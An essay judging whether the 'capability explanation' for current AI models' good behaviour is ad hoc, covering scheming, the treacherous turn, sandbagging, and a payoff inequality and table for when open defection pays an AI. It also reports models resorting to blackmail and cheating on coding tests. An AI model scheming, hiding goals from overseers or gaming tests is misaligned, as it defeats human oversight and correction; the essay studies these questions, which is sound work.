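# Do today's AI models behave well only because they cannot yet deceive? Judging whether the explanation is ad hoc

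## The explanation and the complaint against it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their behaviour from training. An automatic procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on the developer's measure. Engineers don't write the model's goals into it, and they can't simply read them off afterwards. The core thesis, an influential view in AI safety, is that present training methods tend to produce systems with unintended goals, which they will pursue by deception when deception would help achieve them.

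The core thesis seems to predict visible trouble, but models now talk with millions of people every day and operate software for them, and most of what they do looks benign. Defenders of the thesis reply that current models look aligned (they appear to have the goals their developers intended) because they cannot yet benefit from deceiving. This is the capability explanation. If it is sound, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about how future models will behave. But it may instead be an excuse that lets defenders ignore a test the thesis has failed.

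Philosophers of science call this sort of excuse ad hoc. A hypothesis is ad hoc when someone adopts it to save a theory from contrary evidence and it is defective for that reason. They have never agreed on exactly what the defect is.

### Scheming

The deception at issue is called scheming, or deceptive alignment, and it means behaving well to gain the chance to pursue a hidden goal later. Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeper who plans to steal from it. In her first year, the owner checks the ledger every Friday and must sign every payment. She could steal a few hundred pounds at most, and she would lose her job, so she keeps perfect books. After a year of this, the owner gives her sole authority over the account, which is the chance she was waiting for.

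An owner can't tell from accurate books whether his bookkeeper is honest or biding her time, because the books would be the same either way. He can get other evidence by calling her previous employers, finding out whether she understands the accounts well enough to falsify them, or leaving cash out when she believes nobody is watching. But if he suspects every careful bookkeeper of biding her time, no ledger could ever refute his view, and most of us would want to hear his reasons before firing anyone.

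### What a failed prediction refutes

The core thesis alone predicts nothing about this year's chatbots. It implies that we should be seeing misbehaviour by now only if we also assume that present models already have the goals in question, that deception would already be to their advantage, and that people would catch at least some of it. These are auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions a theory needs before it predicts anything observable.

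The French physicist Pierre Duhem drew the general lesson in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). One of his examples was the old theory that light consists of particles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found light slower in water. Most physicists concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem objected that the prediction depended on a group of assumptions, including Newton's account of how matter attracts and repels the particles, and that the experiment showed only that at least one of them was false. In general, if a theory T and auxiliaries A₁, A₂ and A₃ together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then at least one of the four is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

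Defenders of the capability explanation keep the core thesis and give up the assumption that deception would already benefit today's models. This is logically consistent, but an astrologer can be just as consistent in blaming every failed forecast on an inaccurate time of birth, so consistency alone is weak support. Duhem thought that physicists use "good sense" to decide which claim to give up, and much of later philosophy of science tries to work out what good sense is.

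### The complaint

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) forcefully make the charge of excuse-making in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that builds AI to automate work, and they open by remarking that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, as does anyone who has made a career of warning about AI, but these stakes don't show which side is right.

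Barnett and colleagues are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the core thesis. The book goes well beyond that thesis, arguing that AIs from anything like present training methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than we are, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask that the theory have some support from systems that people can examine now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only predictions concern future superintelligent machines.

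The essay's evidence is how AI models behave in ordinary use. People use them in a vast range of situations absent from the training data, and developers keep giving them new tools and powers. Yet people rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone, though such plotting is what the theory "would most naturally predict". Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage the essay quotes, reply that we can learn little from such behaviour. They argue that a model's assurance that it is friendly is poor evidence about its internal state, because developers trained it repeatedly until it gave that assurance, and many different goals could lead a system to behave well in some situations.

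Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone, and one could even argue that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. But without specific evidence that she wants to kill her coworkers, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible and nobody entertains it. Barnett and colleagues hold that the same is true of the hypothesis that today's AIs are hiding malicious motives.

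The cookie example only partly fits AI models. We already know a great deal about coworkers, including that hardly any of them are poisoners, while how common unintended goals are among trained models is in dispute. Nor has anybody spent months rewarding the coworker for seeming nice, as happens when models are trained. Still, an argument that would make anyone's kindness worthless as evidence proves too much, so defenders of the core thesis need a reason for suspicion that applies to AI models but not to coworkers in general.

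The essay's other main charge is that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact". Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI alignment long before language models arrived. According to Barnett and colleagues, the pair foresaw neither these models nor how easily developers would get systems of today's ability to behave in a friendly way, and when the evidence came in they maintained that their theories had been compatible with it all along. The essay suggests that they may have been reinterpreting their old claims, or that those claims may have been vague enough to fit anything. Readers can check whether earlier texts already contained the capability explanation.

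The essay faults the theory both for making no testable predictions about present systems and for predicting plots that nobody has found. These complaints seem to conflict, since a theory can hardly do both at once. The most charitable reading is that they describe a sequence. The thesis, taken naturally, predicts visible misbehaviour. When none appears, defenders add that the models are not yet able to deceive, and the theory no longer makes that prediction. This is the charge that the explanation is ad hoc, and it is more interesting than simply calling the theory unfalsifiable.

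Today's models do sometimes behave badly. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think support their view, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and all too human, whereas the theory predicted something alien. S.K., a critic of the essay, doubts that the behaviour is so human. Hardly any person would start playing MechaHitler because they were told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which is roughly the instruction Grok's developers had given it. The dispute over "alien" matters less here than how the evidence is counted. Anyone who counts the blackmail as evidence for the core thesis needs to explain why all the polite service isn't evidence against it, and the capability explanation is meant to do that.

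### Arguments that never lose

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raises a different suspicion in the essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, about how arguments for catastrophe seem to survive every objection. As Gyges retells it in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, 1a3orn argues that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is a compelling meme than because any particular argument has convinced them, and that having many arguments is not a merit in itself.

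*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts a model by the economist Philip Trammell of how a belief can come to look unbeatable without being true. People meet a surprising claim and hear a first round of arguments. How strong the arguments seem to each listener is their true strength plus some random error. Those who find them weak leave, and those who find them strong stay for another round. After a few rounds, nearly everyone remaining is a believer. The problem is worse if the case is a long chain of plausible steps, because the doubters leave at different steps, and each doubter's objection looks mistaken to almost everyone who knows the answer to it. 1a3orn, in remarks that Noosphere89 quotes, adds that a movement that presents a bad argument early will face fewer objections later, much as an advance-fee swindle uses an implausible opening letter to put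 off people who would have caused trouble. Natural selection among belief systems would produce this effect even if nobody intended it.

The filter could explain why the capability explanation goes unrefuted among people who accept it, whether or not it is true. This does not show that the explanation is false, and a similar filter presumably operates among sceptics. One commenter under the post, Raemon, had the opposite experience. Reading the critics over about four years raised his confidence in the risk, because they seemed to him to miss the main points. Noosphere89 grants that this is some evidence but maintains that arguments that have passed through such a filter can provide only a little.

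Gyges adds a charge closer to that of Barnett and colleagues, that people who believe doom is inevitable have not said what would make them give up the thesis. Gyges thinks two developments should have changed their minds by now. Powerful AI turned out to need enormous amounts of computing and electricity, so it will probably not appear in somebody's basement, and human values turned out to be fairly easy to convey to a language model. Since the believers have not changed their position, Gyges infers that it never rested on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Gyges's piece objected that most believers think doom is likely, not inevitable. The distinction matters here because the core thesis concerns what training tends to produce, and a tendency can hold despite many exceptions. The second development also leaves the thesis partly untouched,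 since a system may understand perfectly well what people value and still have different goals.

### The reply

The most direct published reply is S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which reproduces the whole essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, with comments between the paragraphs. In response to the remark that nobody catches AIs plotting to kill everyone, S.K. observes that no known model can live independently of human will or take over, and that a model that did somehow destroy mankind would gain nothing from it.

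In its strongest form, the argument is that a system with a hidden goal will act on it openly only if it expects to do better that way than by waiting. An open attempt would fail at present, because the model depends on people to keep it running and developers who noticed the attempt could retrain it or switch it off. By behaving well, the model gives up little and keeps the chance to pursue its goal later. A system that understood its position would therefore behave well, and the core thesis predicts good behaviour now for the same reason that it predicts bad behaviour later. If this is right, the record that Barnett and colleagues cite against the thesis does not conflict with it. S.K. adds that the best current models are probably aware when they are being tested, and that models which do not believe they can escape or take over may not bother to try.

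Under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter defends the thesis, arguing that there are good reasons to expect that the relevant behaviour will not appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. This commenter thinks that current models cannot construct a strategy for deceiving their trainers, whereas S.K. mostly describes them as able to see that deception would not benefit them. In the same reply, S.K. also suggests that training may not yet have produced the dangerous goals, and cites AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a company's models stay loyal for several generations and turn against it only after training has come to reward success more than helpfulness. So "cannot yet deceive profitably" may mean that the models lack the skill, the goal or the opportunity, and evidence that they lack one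 is not evidence that they lack the others.

The dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* satirizes the complaint that a suspicion is "unfalsifiable". A spokesman for a firm called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated defends its record against an Epistemologist who suspects a swindle. The Epistemologist cannot say with certainty that the next investors will not get their money back in two years, since enough new investors might keep the firm going that long, so the spokesman calls the suspicion unfalsifiable. A Ponzi scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so we should expect it to pay promptly until the day it collapses. But we also know how such schemes operate, and an auditor could check the firm's books for earnings. The dialogue and the cookie example both start from a good record but support opposite conclusions, because we know different things about each case apart from the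 record.

Critics have another reply to S.K. that does not depend on the cookie example. If deception benefits a model only when it ends in taking over the world, then every clean record short of that point fits the thesis, and the decisive test comes too late for anyone to use the result. Barnett and colleagues argue that there is a wide middle range between an AI that can do nothing and one that can do anything, in which systems could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They place Microsoft somewhere in that range, because it is hard to shut off but unable to conquer the earth. They expect people to see problems in this range and correct them. S.K. replies by citing AI 2027 again, where the generation just before the rebellious one is already misaligned and nobody notices, because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. But AI 2027 is a scenario, so it is evidence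 of little beyond what its writers expect. There is still a real disagreement about whether deception starts to benefit a model in small matters, where people can catch it, or only in very large ones.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Adding an assumption to save a theory is not in itself a fault. Astronomers did it in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law held exactly so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead kept the law and supposed an unseen planet lay beyond Uranus. Working separately, they calculated its position from the deviations. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory searched the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the prediction.

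Le Verrier then tried the same kind of explanation for Mercury. The point where Mercury comes nearest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and in 1859 he reported that the pull of the known planets left about 38 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree; later astronomers raised the figure to 43.) He proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the face of the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person and believed him, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, often during eclipses, but none of the reported sightings held up. Some proposed clouds of matter too thin to see as a planet instead. This time the fault lay in Newton's theory, and in November 1915 Albert Einstein derived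 the missing 43 arcseconds from his general theory of relativity without an extra planet.

Le Verrier had defended Newton's theory in the same way both times, by proposing an unseen planet, and Duhem's logic gave no way to distinguish the two cases at the time. Vulcan's absence does not make the hypothesis ad hoc in retrospect, because a respectable hypothesis can turn out false, and astronomers could at least look for Vulcan with telescopes. The retreat to matter that nobody could see as a planet is more suspect, though we would still want to know whether anything else could have revealed that matter.

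Four criteria might settle what Duhem left to good sense. Independent testability requires that the auxiliary be testable by evidence other than the evidence it was introduced to explain. Excess content, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's criterion, requires that the amended theory make predictions that its predecessor did not, and that some of them come true. Michael Strevens's version of the Bayesian criterion depends on how plausible the auxiliary is and how much probability the theory loses once its prediction has failed. Samuel Schindler's coherence criterion requires that the theory or accepted background theories give good reason to believe the auxiliary rather than its denial. Before applying any of these to the capability explanation, we have to define "cannot yet deceive profitably" and find out whether anyone held the explanation before the well-behaved models arrived. We can then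 apply the four criteria in turn and, finally, consider which to follow where they disagree.

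## Stating the explanation precisely enough to judge it

The sentence "current models cannot yet deceive profitably" could mean three things. The models may lack the skill to deceive, they may lack any goal that deception would serve, or they may already be hiding such a goal and lack the opportunity to act on it. The bookkeeper in the earlier example had the skill and the goal and was waiting for an opportunity. But the owner would have found the same accurate books if the bookkeeper had known too little accounting to falsify them, or if she had no wish to steal until after her promotion.

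Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider how a developer might argue that a system is safe from scheming. They split the probability of disaster into three factors:

P(disaster) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(disaster, if it schemes)

Suppose the product is 1%. If the first factor is 0.01 and the others are 1, the model almost certainly cannot scheme. If the last factor is 0.01 and the others are 1, the model is certainly scheming already, and only its weakness protects us. Balesni and colleagues think any actual figures would very likely be miscalibrated. Still, because both cases give the same 1%, we cannot infer why today's models behave well from the claim that they are unlikely to do much harm.

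### Missing skill

A model may have unintended goals but know too little about its own situation, or plan too poorly, to use deception in pursuing them. It would be like a toddler who wants the biscuits but hasn't worked out that looking uninterested would help. On this reading, the model's good behaviour is sincere only in the sense that the model isn't pretending, and it might behave quite differently if it were cleverer.

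Balesni and colleagues call the missing ability scheming reasoning. A model has it if, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, it can realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, decide whether to play along, evade the oversight or change the overseers' goals, and then carry out that decision. Experimenters can supply the goal, so they can test for the ability without knowing whether the model has such a goal of its own. One clear success shows that the model has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model may be using that same ability to mislead its examiners by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

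Being able to scheme is also different from being able to scheme unnoticed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some may be able to scheme only in that text, where a monitor could easily detect it. Others might disguise their scheming or do it entirely in their internal computations. Balesni and colleagues judged in November 2024 that the leading systems were on the verge of being able to reason about scheming, but only in ways that people could oversee with dedicated effort. So a defender who says that models lack the skill should specify whether they cannot form a deceptive plan or cannot conceal one.

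### Missing goal

A model that can deceive has no reason to do so if deception would get it nothing it wants. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, it must care about what happens after the current episode, and it must believe that performing well now will help it or other AIs gain power later. An episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to get good results. On the missing-goal reading, today's models don't meet the second requirement. A model that has ten minutes to finish a coding task and doesn't care what happens afterwards has little use for power it would gain later.

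On this reading, such a model's good behaviour is sincere. The model may have unintended short-term goals, such as getting a program to pass its tests by any means, but it isn't waiting until it can deceive. To disprove this reading, researchers would have to find a model that regularly gives up success on its current task for a later outcome nobody asked for, and that pursues the same outcome across unrelated tasks.

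The missing-goal reading makes the core thesis somewhat harder to defend. If present training methods have so far produced no goals worth deceiving for, a defender of the thesis must add that such goals will come with longer training or greater ability. Carlsmith thinks long-range goals are more likely in models trained on long tasks, such as making money for a company over the next year, and he expects commercial pressure to lead developers to build such models. But he also points out that until a model understands its own training, a long-range goal will sometimes lead it to sacrifice reward, and training will then penalise the goal. If long training never produces these goals, the core thesis will be false even though the claim about today's models is true.

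### Missing opportunity

On the missing-opportunity reading, current models already meet all three of Carlsmith's requirements. They understand their position, have long-range goals that their developers did not intend, and behave well only because openly acting on those goals would not yet succeed. Describing such a model as "not yet capable of deception" is therefore a mistake, since it is deceiving its developers whenever it behaves well. The deception already benefits the model by protecting it from being retrained.

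Some researchers are planning for models of this kind. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offering deals to misaligned AIs that are developed too early to have a good chance of taking over, in return for their help against more dangerous AIs later. The proposal requires a model that is already hiding its misalignment.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan states the strongest form of this reading in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American. He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The two behave identically before that date, so Arvan concludes that no research could tell them apart before it was too late.

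The comparison alone does not establish that conclusion, because researchers can do more than read a model's answers. They could refute the missing-opportunity explanation for a particular model by showing that it cannot reason about its overseers or that it has no long-range goals. They could also give the model a seemingly safe chance to act on a hidden goal and see whether it repeatedly declines, though a model that suspects a trap will decline too.

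If a model sees the point of deceiving but behaves well because it knows it lies badly, it is already acting strategically and belongs here rather than under missing skill.

### When defection pays

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts the conditions for a dangerous bid for power into agency, motivation and incentives, which correspond fairly well to skill, goal and opportunity. He thinks existing AI agents satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation. Whether a model makes such a bid would then depend largely on its incentives, which he thinks people often analyse too little. Those incentives depend on how the model's best way of going rogue compares with its best way of not doing so, as well as on whether power would be useful to it.

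We can state the comparison as an inequality. Let open defection mean acting on a hidden goal now instead of continuing to cooperate. It might be an attempt by the model to copy itself onto an outside computer, or only a false report that a program passed its tests. The act is open in the sense that people could discover it, although the model may hope they won't. Let p be the model's chance of success, G what it gains by succeeding, C what it loses if people catch it, and V the value to it of continuing to cooperate. Open defection pays when

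pG − (1 − p)C > V

or, solving for p, when p > (V + C)/(G + C).

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to go on the run afterwards. With p at 0.5, the inequality reduces to G > C + 2V, so the theft has to be worth more to her than the harm of being caught plus twice the value of her current life. G is the value of the money to her as a fugitive, minus any distaste for lying and stealing. An employee who likes her job and hates lying may therefore stay honest even with a 50% chance of getting away with the theft.

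The readings differ in how they explain why a model does not defect. If it lacks the skill, it never makes the comparison. If it lacks the goal, G is too small to make defection worthwhile even if success were certain. If it lacks the opportunity, G is large but p is too low. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic writing on AI risk imagined a superintelligence that could take over very easily, which puts p close to 1. In that case C hardly matters, and the model defects as long as G exceeds V. For weaker systems all four quantities matter, as some invented figures show.

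| Case | G | C | V | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large attempt | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Large attempt, with a better chance expected later | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Small, cheap deception | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Small deception whose discovery would ruin the large plan | 12 | 50 | 1 | 0.82 |

A model with a 20% chance of success should not attempt the large defection but should attempt the small, low-stakes one. Small deceptions are also usually easier to carry out. So if models have hidden goals that small deceptions would serve, and their chances of success rise gradually as they become more capable, small, low-stakes deceptions should become worthwhile before large ones, which people can check.

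A defender can resist it by pointing to the bottom row. If developers who catch a model in one small lie will examine it closely and retrain it, the lie puts the model's whole long-range plan at risk. C is then large even though G is small, and the model should behave well even in small matters. This is a fair reply, but it requires models that plan far ahead and expect even minor lies to have serious consequences, so it is incompatible with the missing-skill or missing-goal reading. It also fails if developers in fact tolerate small lies and the models know it.

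People also disagree about V. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* puts the value of the "best benign alternatives" very close to zero for such AIs, expecting almost no overlap between their values and ours. With V at zero, the threshold falls to 0.33 for the large attempt and 0.08 for the small deception. But we can partly influence V. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* compares an AI's best compliant option with its best defiant one, and a promise of compensation makes compliance more attractive. V should also include the chance of defecting later under better conditions, as in the second row of the table, so a patient schemer may let a fairly good opportunity pass.

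G, C and V measure how much the model cares about outcomes, which need not be proportional to the money or power it gets. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has an even chance of seizing the universe. It will cooperate only if people offer it more than half the universe. A second AI gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) from w dollars, so each further dollar matters less. If it sees a 50% chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that people would pay it as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. It would also prefer that offer to a theft of $10 with a 99% chance of success. Under the same formula, an AI a little over seven times as risk-averse would choose the theft. Risk aversion makes grand rebellion less attractive, but enough of it makes petty theft more attractive, which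 strengthens the expectation that small deceptions come first.

### Symbols and dates

The later arguments use h for the core thesis and a for the claim that the models in question are capable enough for h to show in their behaviour. Not-a, the denial of a, is the capability explanation, which is true if the models lack the skill, the goal or the opportunity. ("Capable" is a slightly odd word for having a goal, but the capability explanation is usually stated this way.) The observed behaviour is e, which includes occasional blackmail and cheating as well as polite service.

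In these symbols, Duhem's point is that e, being mostly benign, counts against h and a together without showing which is wrong. Together, h and not-a fit e much better.

Both a and e need dates, because models change quickly. Let a₂₀₂₃ be the claim that the models of 2023 were capable enough, and a₂₀₂₆ the same claim about the models of late 2026, with e₂₀₂₃ and e₂₀₂₆ for what people observed. Someone may reasonably deny a₂₀₂₃ and accept a₂₀₂₆. Evidence that a chatbot in 2023 could not keep a lie consistent does not bear directly on a₂₀₂₆, and a skilful lie told by a model in 2026 does not show that the excuse was wrong in 2023. The claim h needs no date because it is about what a kind of training tends to produce, but if training methods change enough, someone will have to decide whether h still covers them.

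### The rival thesis

A simpler account of the same behaviour is that training yields roughly the dispositions it rewards. Developers reward models for being helpful and honest, so the models mostly are. Barnett and colleagues write, "You do get what you train for." Their example is that a person raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

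Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues think learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They expect this finer control to tie a model's motives much more closely to its training.

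A defender of the core thesis will answer that training rewards only what a model does. A schemer that behaves perfectly earns the same reward as an honest model, so fine control over behaviour need not give fine control over motives. Carlsmith's basic worry is that a very wide range of goals could lead a model to perform well in training as a way to gain power. The rival thesis therefore also requires that training find honest motives more readily than strategic ones. One reason to believe this is that, as Carlsmith acknowledges, scheming takes extra reasoning, which may reduce the model's performance.

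On the rival thesis, good behaviour does not usually conceal a further plan, but this does not mean that models are good. If graders prefer flattery, training should produce models that flatter, and if a program can pass its tests by cheating, training should produce models that cheat. Carlsmith calls a model that directly pursues whatever goal the training process specifies a "training saint", but he adds that even such a model can be misaligned and dangerous. Defenders of the rival thesis have to be careful with the word "roughly". If they explain each new piece of misbehaviour by finding, afterwards, some reward that might have encouraged it, the rival thesis becomes as hard to refute as critics say the core thesis is.

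On both the rival thesis and the missing-goal reading, today's models are sincere. The two differ on what further training will do, so evidence that models are sincere now can't decide between them. That evidence would, however, count heavily against the missing-opportunity reading.

### Sliding between readings

Suppose Ruth doubts the core thesis and Tom defends it. Ruth says the assistant on her phone has been honest with her for a year, and Tom says it is too simple to plan a deception. She shows him an experiment in which the same model, given a goal, lied to its overseers and kept up the lie under questioning. Tom replies that the experimenters supplied the goal, and that the model has no goal of its own worth lying for. Ruth concludes that the model is sincere when it is honest with her. Tom answers that she can't know that, because it would look just the same if it were hiding something.

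Each of Tom's answers is reasonable by itself. But he first said the assistant lacked the skill to deceive, then said it lacked the goal when the experiment went against him, and then said it lacked the opportunity when lacking the goal turned out to imply that the assistant was sincere. He never became less confident in the core thesis.

Tom could instead have said he was unsure which reading was right. Suppose he began with 80% confidence in the core thesis, split into 40% for missing skill, 20% for missing goal and 20% for missing opportunity, and gave the other 20% to the rival thesis. The experiment rules out missing skill for this model. If the result was equally likely under the three remaining views, each rises to a third, and the core thesis falls from 80% to about 67%. Tom slides between readings because he gives all the confidence he lost in one to the other two and none to Ruth's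 rival thesis.

Critics can also slide between readings, by treating evidence against one as evidence against all of them. An experiment showing that a model can lie well refutes only the missing-skill reading, and it removes one reason to doubt that the model is already lying. Applying different readings to different models can be legitimate. For example, someone might think that models lacked the skill in 2023 and now lack only the opportunity, as long as they say when the change happened and what they would expect to see as a result.

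### "Yet" without a threshold

In 2023, Ruth asks Tom why the models aren't misbehaving as his theory predicts, and he says they aren't capable enough yet. Three years later, she asks about far more capable models and gets the same answer. She then asks what a model would have to do before he counted it as capable enough. Tom says it would have to be able to get away with misbehaving, and that they'll find out when one can.

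The only sign Tom would accept that a is true is the bad behavior that h predicts. Whenever models behave well, he concludes not-a, whatever else they can do, so h is never tested. Arvan's example shows how easily this happens. He imagined a model that would begin lying on 1 January 2026, and now that the date has passed, anyone can choose a later one.

To avoid this, Tom has to give a threshold that people can recognise without waiting for a disaster. If he thinks models lack the skill, he can name a test of scheming reasoning and say what score would change his mind. If he thinks they lack the goal, he can say what length of training task should produce one. If he thinks they lack the opportunity, he should estimate p, G, C and V for particular acts, including small ones, and say which should become worthwhile first. The threshold needn't be sharp, just as we can recognise clear cases of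 baldness without knowing the exact number of hairs that separates bald from not bald.

Carlsmith comes closer to this than Tom does. He gives a probability of about 25% that a model will perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. He specifies a model that is coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than human level, and trained by standard methods on diverse, long, real-world tasks. He calls the number a gut estimate, and people could disagree about whether "somewhat better than human level" covers models that surpass people at only some tasks. But someone who used these conditions to explain a model's good behavior would at least have to say which of them the model failed to meet.

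## Checking whether the explanation came before the evidence

In everyday speech, people call an explanation ad hoc when they think someone made it up to get out of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) points out that this describes the person's motive, not the content of the explanation, and that it isn't clear what is wrong with the motive. Le Verrier proposed Neptune to get Newton's theory out of trouble, and he was right. But when Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory explains data only after the fact, they are partly making a claim about dates, which we can check.

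OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who gave the capability explanation before ChatGPT's release did not invent it to explain away ChatGPT's good behavior.

### The record from 2014 to 2023

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. In a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" he imagines a long period in which AI systems gradually improve and are used more widely. Accidents come from poor judgement, so cleverer systems have fewer of them, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Eventually developers test a very advanced system in a closed environment and let it out because it behaves cooperatively. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence may make a weak system safer but a strong one more dangerous. In what he calls the treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates, "increasingly so, as it gets smarter",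 then attacks without warning once it is strong enough.

This is mainly the missing-opportunity reading. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* summarises the reasons a weak agent might have for cooperating: it cannot yet take what it wants by force, or stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. But Bostrom also describes an AI whose only goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it pleases him by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better. Until it has that idea it isn't hiding anything, so its early good behaviour fits the missing-skill reading.

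Bostrom expects an AI's behaviour to change once it is capable enough to win. As with Tom's "yet", the clearest sign that a model had reached that level would be an attack.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment". It gave three conditions under which a trained model with a different goal would pretend to share the goal its training rewards. The model must care about what happens after its next training update, understand that training is selecting it for some objective and roughly what that objective is, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

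They illustrate this with a model that repeatedly leaves a room by one of two exits. Training rewards exit B, but the model wants to use exit A as often as it can. If it takes A immediately, training will probably remove its preference for A. If it takes B until training stops, it keeps the preference and can use A from then on. On the missing-goal reading, the model doesn't care about later rounds, so it has no reason to wait. On the missing-skill reading, it has a reason but doesn't see it, because it doesn't know it is in training. A model that meets all three conditions will take B during training and switch to A afterward.

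Hubinger and colleagues did not name a capability level, but in the simplest version of their story the model's behaviour changes when training ends, which has a known date. Models already in public use have largely finished their training and still mostly behave well. A defender can answer that developers could still withdraw or retrain a misbehaving model, so the threat of modification hasn't ended. This is reasonable, but it means we no longer know when to expect the change.

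Barnett and colleagues aim their charge at Yudkowsky in particular, so his writing matters too. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), he argued that many problems of aligning a superintelligence will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, and he gave the example of a system deceiving its programmers. He did not say how capable a system must be before that problem appears.

A month later, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) described an imaginary model called Alex. Its developers train it on a wide range of computer tasks by rewarding what human judges like. The judges sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood to the truth, so Alex gets more reward by working out what they will reward than by being honest. This strategy makes Alex look well behaved while people can still correct it. Once many copies of Alex are doing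 research faster than anyone can follow, people lose that control, and seizing power may serve Alex better than pleasing them. This is again the missing-opportunity reading, and Cotra names the ability to do most of the work of scientific and technical research as a level that people could recognise before a disaster.

Cotra also warns that if developers punish early attempts at misbehaviour, they may teach the model to be patient instead of honest. She wrote this four months before ChatGPT was released, so she was not responding to its behaviour. But the possibility she describes makes later evidence hard to interpret. If misbehaviour appears and then disappears after further training, the developers may have fixed the problem or taught the model to hide it.

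Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* came out in November 2023, when the public had been using ChatGPT for a year. His conditions are the most detailed of the four, and because a model could fail any of them, they are compatible with all three readings. But they describe when a model's good behaviour would become strategic, not when it would stop, so a model that met them might look exactly as it did before.

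| Text | Date | Why a model behaves well now | When its behaviour should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | July 2014 | Mainly missing opportunity, sometimes missing skill | When it is strong enough to win |
| Hubinger and colleagues | June 2019 | Any of the three, depending on which condition fails | When it no longer expects modification |
| Cotra | July 2022 | Missing opportunity | When it can do most research and people lose control of it |
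| Carlsmith | November 2023 | Any of the three | No level given for open misbehaviour |

Four years before the first GPT model, Bostrom expected weak systems to behave well, and to behave better for a while as they improved. The charge that defenders invented the explanation after seeing the evidence is therefore wrong about the general idea.

### Foreseeing the behaviour without foreseeing the systems

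Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models that developers could so easily make friendly. The dates above do not refute this criticism. Bostrom argued that an AI with the wrong goals would look friendly while weak, which is different from foreseeing that a company could turn a program trained to continue text into a patient tutor within a few years.

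Barnett had made a broader version of the objection in a 2024 LessWrong thread about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20%. He was frustrated that they made so few new predictions about the time before the catastrophe. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict some earlier event.

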